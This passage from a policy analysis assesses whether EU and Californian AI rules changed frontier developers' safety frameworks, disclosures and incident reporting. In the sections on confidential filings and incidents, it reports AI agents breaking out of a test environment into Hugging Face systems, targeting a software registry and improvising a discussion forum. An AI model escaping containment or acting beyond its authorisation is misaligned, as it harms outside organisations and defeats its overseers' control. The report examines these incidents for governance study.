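A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce these results. If the EU date made no difference, any two of the eight revisions could equally well have been the early ones. There are 28 possible pairs, and 3 of them give a rise at least as large as the real one:

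3 / 28 ≈ 11%

For the Californian date, which has three early revisions, the probability is 11 in 56, or about 20%. Neither result passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance. With so few revisions, only the most extreme pattern could have passed for the August 2025 date. If the two revisions before it had been the two most complete of all, the probability would have been 1 in 28, or 3.6%.

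The groups also contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in the table from both before and after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

The table omits xAI's 88 material changes, which belong in the comparison if a company that publishes no account of its changes is counted as having identified none of them. Including them would shrink the rise at the Californian date to 3 points (69% to 72%) and increase the rise at the EU date to 19 points (57% to 76%). The table also omits four revisions for which Anthropic published marked-up copies between April and July 2026. Including those would lower the later share, although the one that Zhu traced contained only five material changes.

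Neither the Code nor California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's rules on frameworks, requires developers to explain every commitment they change, so a high share is not evidence that a developer broke either law.

Most changes were still not fully identified after both dates, so eight revisions are enough to show that the laws did not produce complete public accounts. Whether the accounts would have been less complete without the laws cannot be determined from these revisions.

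### Telling imitation from competitive pressure

Competitors can influence a framework through imitation or competitive pressure. A developer imitates a rival when it adopts the rival's practice because the practice looks useful, respectable or merely sufficient. It is under competitive pressure when keeping a commitment would mean losing customers or a technical lead to rivals without that commitment.

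Imitation and competitive pressure should leave different evidence. An imitator's text should appear after the rival's and resemble it, and imitation can make a framework stricter as easily as looser. Competitive pressure should mainly affect burdensome commitments, such as pausing a training run, and have little effect on easy ones, such as publishing a changelog. The pressure should also ease if rivals accept the same restraint.

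The evidence that pressure from competitors led to the changes below consists mostly of the wording of the changes and the companies' stated reasons. The best evidence would be internal records in which staff weighed a delay against a competitor's launch, or a developer restoring a commitment after its rivals had made the same one, but there is no public example of either for these changes.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

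Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment appeared in the first version, from 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026).

Anthropic had begun to soften this promise well before either law applied. Zhu found that in October 2024 Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and did not mention the change in its account of the revision. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still contained narrower promises. Anthropic would pause training a new model if it became as capable as another model that needed stronger security, and that security was not ready. As a further measure, it would delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

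Version 3.0 dropped both promises on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

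Whether Anthropic paused used to depend on its own readiness, but under the new rule it also depends on its rivals' progress. This is very strong evidence of competitive pressure, because a company that had decided pauses were unnecessary would have no reason to promise to pause when it was ahead.

Anthropic also gave this kind of reason publicly. In the announcement, which Zhu quotes, it said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and that the whole industry needed to address some risks together. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A reason that a company gives years in advance is harder to dismiss as an excuse, and the company is less likely to have copied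 a rival's clause.

Technical difficulty probably contributed. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which required safeguards it might not have been able to build in time. But difficulty alone would only have led to a pause. Competition explains why Anthropic was no longer willing to commit to one.

The stated reason does not cover everything in the revision, version 3.0. Anthropic made 86 material changes and weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments. Its explanation ran to more than 14,000 words but did not mention, for example, that the company had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic provides marked-up copies of the versions immediately before and after 3.0, but not of 3.0 itself. Competition explains the most prominent of the 56 changes to commitments, but that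 does not show that it caused the others.

EU rules are unlikely to have caused the change, because the Code pushes developers toward stricter practice. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and the Future of Life Institute's text of that measure makes no exception for competitors' actions. The Code can therefore limit Anthropic even though the company's voluntary policy no longer contains a general promise to pause. However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the limit.

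OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the same condition. A rule that binds everyone should reduce competitive pressure. If Anthropic had expected the Code to hold its rivals back, it would have had less reason to describe its own restraint as unilateral. Its decision suggests that it did not expect this, at least while the Commission could not yet impose fines. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July, less than a month before enforcement began, still included the appendix on competitors.

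### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's provisions

OpenAI had added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. Zhu notes that OpenAI openly listed the clause in its changelog.

The clause is about competitive pressure almost by definition, since a rival's lack of safeguards triggers it. It came three months before the Commission published the Code, so the final text cannot have prompted it, and nothing in the Code's aims would have encouraged it. But the clause only permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, and an archive of policy documents cannot show whether the company has ever done so under it. The clause is therefore evidence that OpenAI wanted this freedom, not that it changed how it protects its models.

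Google DeepMind's provision is harder to classify. Since September 2025, its framework has allowed the company to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with competitors' models.

The idea has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. The problem is what happens when everyone reasons this way. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers accept any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. After ten such releases, the risk could have grown by:

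1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

No developer would have added more than 5%, and each could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

Google may have adopted the provision because of pressure, or it may have been imitating another company. Microsoft had already written in February 2025 that it would consider how much a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download. Competition clauses can spread this way, since a developer risks less criticism for adding one after another leading developer has published its own.

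Pressure from the same race explains the three provisions as a group better than copying does, although this explanation is weakest for Google. Copying could explain why the provisions appeared within about ten months of one another, but companies that were copying would probably have ended up with more similar rules. OpenAI's provision depends on a rival's missing safeguards, Google's on the danger already present in the market, and Anthropic's on whether it has a lead.

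Google added its provision in the same revision where it adopted the Code's risk assessment steps and harmful manipulation category. The EU and competition can therefore push one document in opposite directions at once, so whether a framework became stricter or looser overall doesn't reliably show whether EU rules affected it.

### Microsoft and the legal minimum

Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly framework reviews "to align with regulatory obligations" was part of a broader revision in February 2026. Microsoft introduces the whole revision in its changelog as an update following the completion of the Code, New York's RAISE Act and SB 53. The table compares the review period and three other changes with the two sets of rules that had already taken effect.

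| Practice | Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2026 | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence | At least once a year |
| Publishing revisions | When adopted, where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material | Updates go to the AI Office within five business days | Within 30 days, if material |
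| Repeating the full capability assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a model's risk profile | Model Reports updated at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | No fixed interval |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Tracked, but without thresholds | Must be assessed | Not covered |

Both the Code and SB 53 would have allowed Microsoft to keep holding reviews twice a year, so "align" here means that Microsoft chose to drop to the minimum.

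A legal minimum could weaken developers' practice in several ways. Companies may come to treat it as the accepted standard, so that doing more brings little credit. Compliance also takes up the time of staff who would otherwise run reviews beyond the minimum. And because SB 53 makes large developers liable for breaking their own frameworks, a developer that promises two reviews a year instead of one has twice as many deadlines to miss and gains no legal benefit.

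But Microsoft may have wanted fewer reviews anyway and found the law a convenient explanation. Its practice also may not have changed much. The second version came a year after the first, with no substantive revision in between, and outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft held a discussion after six months as it had promised. The evidence that the law weakened Microsoft's promise is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that its conduct worsened as a result is weak.

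Microsoft's claim that it loosened one schedule because of the law is more credible because it gave a different reason for loosening another. It dropped the six-month minimum for repeating capability assessments, though it kept a lighter screening of its most advanced models every six months. It attributed this change to "emerging industry standards" and not to regulation. If Microsoft were using the law as an all-purpose excuse, it would probably have cited it for both changes. Following industry standards sounds more like imitation than pressure from competitors.

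One company's case cannot show how a legal minimum affects developers in general. A yearly review requirement could have raised standards at developers that had never set a schedule, and Google DeepMind promised one for the first time in September 2025. If the law were moving all developers towards its minimum, those that had promised less frequent reviews would switch to one every twelve months, and so would those that had promised more frequent ones. Microsoft is a clear example of a company moving down to the minimum, but there would have to be several before anyone could say that the law had reduced the total number of reviews.

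The case also cannot show which law was responsible, since either one's yearly minimum would have been enough. The rest of the revision does not settle this, because Microsoft was clearly working with both. The 30-day deadline for publishing revisions, in the same paragraph as the new review period, comes from SB 53. The revision's coverage of harmful manipulation comes from the Code, and Microsoft closely follows the Code's definition in describing it as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale".

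It is also unclear which law constrained Microsoft more. It may have been California's SB 53, because that law makes developers liable for broken promises. But by the public estimates that CSIS used in May 2026, no Microsoft model exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, so Microsoft may have been following the law before it had to.

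## Counting references to the AI Act in company reports and on Hugging Face

The simplest way to measure the AI Act's influence is to count how often organisations cite it. A search can cover thousands of companies or millions of web pages, which avoids the problem of having so few frontier developers to study. Researchers have made two large counts, one of company disclosures and one of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. In both, only a small minority cited the Act.

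### Company disclosures

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), written with UNESCO, describes how 2,972 companies use and govern AI. The researchers gathered each company's annual reports, privacy policies and web pages about AI. A language model then filled in a survey from these documents, recording only what they stated explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers.

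Only 13% of the companies reported adhering to any AI governance framework. Of those companies, 53% named the AI Act, 12% the American NIST framework and 10% the ISO/IEC standards. The report also gives 28.7% as the share of companies adhering to a framework, but only 13% fits its results for individual sectors.

The Foundation also published a separate analysis of the companies that cite the Act. According to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, an article for Euronews, 47% of them have their headquarters outside the EU. These percentages imply quite small numbers:

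2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 ≈ 205 companies citing the Act

205 × 0.47 ≈ 96 of them based outside the EU

"Nearly half" sounds like a lot, but most of the sample was from outside the EU. It included 676 companies from continental Europe and 2,296 from elsewhere. If all 676 were in the EU, the rates would be:

EU companies: 109 / 676 ≈ 16%

Other companies: 96 / 2,296 ≈ 4%

EU companies were therefore about four times as likely to cite the Act. The real gap is probably a little larger, because the 676 include some Swiss and Norwegian companies.

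The Foundation interpreted the foreign citations as a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based". Euronews went further and wrote that nearly half of the companies citing the Act had no legal obligation to follow it. The location of their headquarters does not establish this because, as Hajdari's own article explains, the Act also covers foreign organisations if people in the EU use their AI systems or are affected by the outputs. An American bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants in Ireland could have duties under the Act.

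*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, gives this legal reach as one reason the Act may become a global standard. But a foreign company that follows the Act in Europe is just obeying the law, and counting citations cannot show whether it applies the same rules to customers elsewhere. Frankenreiter could make this distinction for the GDPR only because he checked which users each privacy policy covered.

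The sample also provides little evidence about frontier developers. The Foundation gave more places to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, then mostly chose the largest companies in each sector by stock market value and number of employees. The sample therefore includes hundreds of utilities, mining companies and manufacturers. Unlisted developers would have been included only if an investor nominated them. Most companies in the sample use AI systems but do not train frontier models, so the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit matter more to them than its duties for general-purpose models.

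Hajdari reports that non-EU companies citing the Act were more likely than EU companies to have an AI strategy, board oversight and transparency about data. The Act may have contributed, but nearly 40% of the non-EU companies were in information technology, and technology companies would be more likely to have these things anyway. Across the whole sample, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

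### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications. Most items have a "card" describing them, and users can start discussions about them. The platform records every change to an item as a "commit", with a short message from whoever made it.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a study from the University of Passau in Germany, covers the public material created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It searched about 4.2 million cards, one million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages for "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", "AIA" and the law's official number.

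Two of them then read every match and discarded more than half, mostly because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands, and turns up in garbled text. That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. About one card in 3,000 referred to the Act.

Roughly 1,130 of those cards made claims about compliance or who was responsible for it, usually in a sentence or two. Some owners wrote that their model complied with the Act, while others wrote that users were responsible for compliance. Owners rarely explained how anyone had complied. Most of the remaining cards described tools for checking compliance or material for learning about the law, such as a chatbot trained on its text. In nine cards, the owner argued that the Act did not apply.

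Sixteen of the 41 discussions were about compliance, and another 15 alleged that somebody had broken the law. One user started ten of those 15, and others reported that user for spam in three of them. Among the commits, 63 concerned statements about compliance and the other 69 concerned tools or reference material.

One discussion is much better evidence of the AI Act's influence than the totals are. The company that owns the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 wrote that it had retired both, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. This connects the law to a specific decision, and the company had little reason to invent the connection. But it also wanted to tidy up its range of models, so it might have retired these two old ones anyway.

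The rate of references, one in 3,000 cards, does not measure compliance because nobody knows how many of the cards ought to discuss the Act. Many of the three million models on Hugging Face are probably small or specialised ones that the duties for general-purpose models do not cover. The search was also limited to English text in public repositories.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also took only a single snapshot, so their results cannot show whether attention to the AI Act rose when its duties began. Amos and colleagues could connect new wording in privacy policies to the GDPR because they had two decades of earlier versions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also did not count references to other laws, so their results cannot show whether SB 53 received more attention than the AI Act.

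### What a citation can prove

A citation of the AI Act shows that the writer had heard of it, but not necessarily that they understood it. For example, one Hugging Face user argued that a model was too small to be a general-purpose model under the Act, citing a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

A reference to the AI Act is weaker evidence that the law changed anything. A company that set up an AI ethics board years ago can add a sentence about the Act to its annual report without changing how the board works, so a company whose practice had not changed would be almost as likely to cite the Act as one whose practice had. A company may also cite the Act to please a particular audience, as developers may when they credit a law.

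Counting citations also misses companies that respond to EU rules without naming them, as Google DeepMind appears to have done with the Code in its September 2025 framework.

### Summaries of training data

A document that follows an official EU template is much stronger evidence of the EU's influence than a citation, because a company would have little reason to adopt the EU's headings and categories otherwise. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025, provides such a template for the training-data summaries that Article 53 requires. Providers have to use it whether or not they signed the Code, as Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes.

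OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is one such document. OpenAI ticked boxes for the amount of each kind of data, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a million hours of video. It also gave the date it would place the model on the "Union market", confirmed that it had signed the Code, and described how it tries to remove content illegal under EU law.

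The summary's text contains none of the search terms from the Hugging Face study, so a count of citations would miss one of the clearest examples of a developer following the AI Act.

Nearly all the leading developers have now published at least one summary. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. The table gives both counts for twelve developers.

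| Developer | Signed the Code? | Summaries found | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | 14 |
| Amazon | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Cohere | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| IBM | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | No | 3 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | No | 2 | 0 |
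| DeepSeek | No | 1 | 0 |

Meta refused to sign the Code but still published three summaries using the EU's template. The researchers found none from IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER or Almawave, all full signatories. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would therefore show little sign that signing led companies to publish. This is the result one would expect if the AI Act itself led them to publish, since it binds both groups.

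The Chinese company MiniMax never published the safety framework it had promised in the Seoul commitments, but it has published two training-data summaries. This suggests that a binding duty can influence companies that ignored a voluntary commitment, although the comparison is imperfect because a summary takes less work than a framework.

### Could California's AB 2013 explain the summaries?

California also requires developers of generative AI systems that people in the state can use to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. This law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It overlaps with the AI Act but requires different details.

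| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Kinds of source, with large public datasets named | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Fixed size bands for text, images, audio and video | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Collection dates | Required | Required |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Web crawlers | Names, purposes and behaviour | Not required |
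| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the datasets contain protected material |
| First use of the datasets | Not required | Required |
| EU market date and Code signature | Required | Not required |

OpenAI's summary matches the European column. In it, OpenAI names its crawler and the models that produced its synthetic data, but does not say when it first used each dataset. OpenAI may reuse some of the information in California, but it clearly wrote this document for the EU.

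The timing also points to EU enforcement. The EU duty had applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. Yet Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported on 4 March that they had found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Microsoft had published one for its small Phi model, but it was the only one of the five summaries they assessed that failed.

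The summaries appeared shortly before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 23 July. The first versions of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so a product launch does not explain why its summary appeared that week.

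Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement, and the July dates support this suspicion. The companies may instead have needed the extra months to prepare, but this is not very convincing because much smaller teams, including the Swiss AI Initiative, had already published good summaries by March.

The AI Act is therefore almost certainly why these summaries exist in this form. Without it, AB 2013 would still have required developers to disclose some information about training data, so the Act's additional effect is limited to what the EU template adds, such as details about crawlers and opt-outs.

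Even that addition falls short of the template, which calls for the most relevant domain names that a developer crawled. OpenAI listed only types of website, such as "legal and government resources". When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named specific websites. AIAL's researchers have since given OpenAI's summaries C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while the French developer Pleias received A+ for both on one of its summaries.

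Google's Gemini 3 Pro is a rare case where disclosures about the same model can be compared. Before enforcement, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised the model's documentation for describing its training data only in broad categories. Google has since published a summary, which AIAL graded C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. The summary changed what the public could learn about the training data, but it could not have affected Google's choice of data because the model was already finished.

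## What developers file confidentially with the AI Office

The AI Act itself requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish only one document about the model, a summary of its training data. Most other EU paperwork goes to the AI Office, which has to keep much of it confidential. Anyone who judges the EU's influence from public documents alone therefore misses much of the evidence that developers had to produce under EU rules.

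### What the AI Office gets and what the public sees

Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office their safety frameworks, Model Reports, reports of serious incidents and answers to formal requests for information. According to the European Commission, a developer also has to write technical documentation but hands it over only on request, so the AI Office may never have seen the documentation for some models.

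Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report should describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place. A signatory doesn't have to publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", and it doesn't have to summarise its framework if all its models qualify.

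"Necessary" is a vague condition, and the signatory first judges whether it applies. Amazon, for example, signed the Code but has published no new framework since February 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether it decided a summary was unnecessary, had nothing new to summarise, or failed to do what it promised.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The article protects trade secrets and source code in particular, as well as investigations and national security. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for enforcement cases, bars the Commission, with limited exceptions, from disclosing business secrets or other confidential information that it obtains for formal proceedings. The public has no equivalent of the right to see the file that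 a company facing a fine gets once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. Even then, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents.

Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a large developer publishes its framework by default and can redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers of a Californian framework can therefore often tell that a passage is missing, while readers of a summary under the Code usually can't.

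| Document | Sent to the AI Office | Public under EU rules | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted copy | Summary, if necessary | Public, apart from redactions |
| Changes to the framework | Updated copy with a changelog | Updated summary, if necessary | New version and reasons public within 30 days, if material |
| Report on each model | Full Model Report | Summary, if necessary | Public transparency report with summaries |
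| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing | Not required |
| Risks from internal use | Within the general risk assessment | Nothing separate | Approach public in the framework; regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report | Nothing | Confidential report to the state; anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| Replies to information requests | Confidential reply | Nothing | No such procedure |

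California also keeps summaries of internal use and incident reports confidential, and these are the filings that bear most directly on a company's conduct. Its public record has gaps too, such as the compliance framework versions that Anthropic withdrew. The EU and California therefore differ much more in public access to policy documents than to evidence of conduct.

### The requests of August 2026

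The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggested. His firm represents AI providers in dealings with the regulator, which gives him first-hand knowledge of the process but also a commercial reason to stress how demanding it is.

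Press accounts differ on which developers were asked about safety. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. It connects the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright and reports that the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which may reconcile the two accounts.

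The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The safety requests, as Virkkunen described them to Euractiv, asked:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
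- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, according to the summary of the law in the European Commission's *Article 91*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, followed by a fine.

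No reply to the August requests appears to be public. The Commission did not name the companies it had contacted, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they were among them. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and the office sent them requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

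The questions are weak evidence about the quality of the earlier filings. The Code already requires signatories to report on security and outside evaluation, so the AI Office should have had answers on both subjects from OpenAI and Anthropic. It may have asked again because those answers lacked detail. But both companies had security incidents that summer, and a regulator would have had new questions about containment even if the original filings were thorough.

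The requests are also a new possible cause of change. In its public framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts. If it now commits to regular outside testing, the August requests would be an obvious explanation. A researcher who knew which companies had received requests could compare them with the rest, but the comparison would be imperfect. Virkkunen said that some developers got no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission, so the recipients may have been less cooperative from the start.

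### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was internally testing its models' cybersecurity skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and also told the AI Office. The two laws treated the incident very differently.

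Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). For a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gives signatories five days to send an initial report. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act, but Constantin notes that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, OpenAI had no legal duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

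SB 53 has a much higher threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident without physical harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised, such as more than $1 billion in property damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

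An outsider can infer that EU rules probably caused OpenAI's report to the AI Office, since California did not require one and companies rarely notify a foreign regulator without a reason. This is a small effect on conduct. OpenAI reported close to the date when the Commission could begin imposing fines, so the report is not evidence that the duty would have worked equally well a year earlier.

EU rules do not explain why the public found out about the incident. Neither law required OpenAI to publish anything about it, and Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could have disclosed that anyway. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were breached and the developers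 themselves, even though several jurisdictions have reporting duties.

Even the order of events is uncertain. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Benifei helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. If he is right, OpenAI told the public before it told the regulator, and its report to the AI Office may have added little. But the AI Office may have had a confidential report that Benifei did not know about.

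OpenAI did not report two other incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent no formal incident report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other unreported incident, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

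Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the phrase "serious incidents" narrowly. This is plausible because the Hugging Face incident was the most serious of the three. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI did not necessarily break the law. This matters for attribution because a count of incident reports would depend on how the company interprets the rule as well as on how many incidents occurred.

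On 16 September OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions. The AI Office had sent its requests just over three weeks earlier, and at the start of September the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. But the researchers had published their findings about RubyGems only five days before OpenAI's announcement, and over the weekend in between, the heads of leading developers had agreed to strengthen their safety work. Current and former employees had also been raising concerns in public.

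Any one of these pressures could have been enough. The best evidence would be the report on Hugging Face and any later correspondence with the AI Office, because Article 55 calls for information about corrective measures. If OpenAI had promised the AI Office a faster reporting process in July, the researchers' findings could not have been the original reason for it. If the idea first appeared after 11 September, the AI Office would look much less important, but the public cannot tell which happened.

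### How secrecy biases the evidence

The public record is subject to selection bias because a developer's reason for making a change affects whether the change becomes public. A developer that adds a procedure because of the Code may describe it only in a Model Report, while one that adds a procedure because of SB 53 often has to describe it on its website. Public evidence will then understate the EU's influence on internal conduct and may overstate California's.

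An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a developer makes ten changes after the Commission publishes the Code. Four are visible, and outsiders correctly trace one of them to the EU and three to SB 53. The other six appear only in confidential files. If none of the six came from EU rules, the EU's share of all ten changes is:

1 / 10 = 10%

If all six did, the share is:

(1 + 6) / 10 = 70%

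The evidence is consistent with EU rules having caused anywhere from 10% to 70% of the changes, and California's SB 53 the rest. A researcher who counted only the visible changes would attribute 25% to the EU and 75% to California. If the EU's true share is 70%, its rules caused more than twice as many changes as SB 53, rather than a third as many.

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of changes that are hidden, here 60 percentage points. Learning about even some of the hidden changes would narrow it, but studying the four visible ones more carefully would not. If the AI Office established that two of the six hidden changes came from EU rules and two did not, the lower bound would rise to 3/10 and the upper bound would fall to 5/10.

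Real cases are harder because outsiders don't know how many changes are hidden. With sixteen hidden changes instead of six, the range would widen to 5–85%. Researchers also cannot always attribute the visible changes with confidence. And the calculation counts every change equally, although delaying a dangerous release matters far more than rewriting a definition.

OpenAI, for example, maintains a fuller version of its framework under the Code. If that version contains the risk-tier forecast, security goal and manipulation tiers that are missing from the public one, EU rules changed OpenAI's written policy much more than the public can see.

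But the confidential files can also contain little that is new. A company could assemble much of a Model Report from evaluations it was already running for its system card before the Code. It could also forecast its next risk tier in one sentence and never use the forecast to make a decision. The AI Office's reported dissatisfaction with the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic is consistent with this, though those documents may have concerned only the summer's incidents.

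The Code's requirements are specific enough that signatories have probably written some material for the AI Office that they would not otherwise have written. It is much less certain that this work changed how they test and release models. The Model Reports would be unusually helpful in determining that, because they include random samples from evaluations as well as descriptions of policy.

### The case for secrecy

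Some of the secrecy is justified. A full framework may describe how a company protects its model weights, and a Model Report may show which dangerous biological questions a model answered and which attacks got past its safeguards. Publishing these details could help people steal the weights or misuse the model.

Trade secrets are a weaker but still real reason for confidentiality. Internal test results, or a forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier, could reveal a developer's plans for future models to its competitors. But a company can describe almost anything about its models as commercially sensitive, so a regulator that accepted every such claim would publish very little.

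One argument for confidentiality is that companies tell a regulator more if they do not expect the information to appear in the press. This matters most for incident reports, where a company has to admit that something went wrong before it fully understands why. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and frankly.

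If developers' candour depends on confidentiality, publishing every filing would make the filings worse evidence of why developers changed their practice. Developers would write them for journalists and litigants as well as for the AI Office, and the filings would start to resemble the public posts in which developers credit whichever law their audience cares about.

These arguments justify withholding much of the content, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the date a company first filed a framework or the number of developers that have forecasts. Publishing those facts would help considerably with attribution without helping an attacker.

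### Ways to see more

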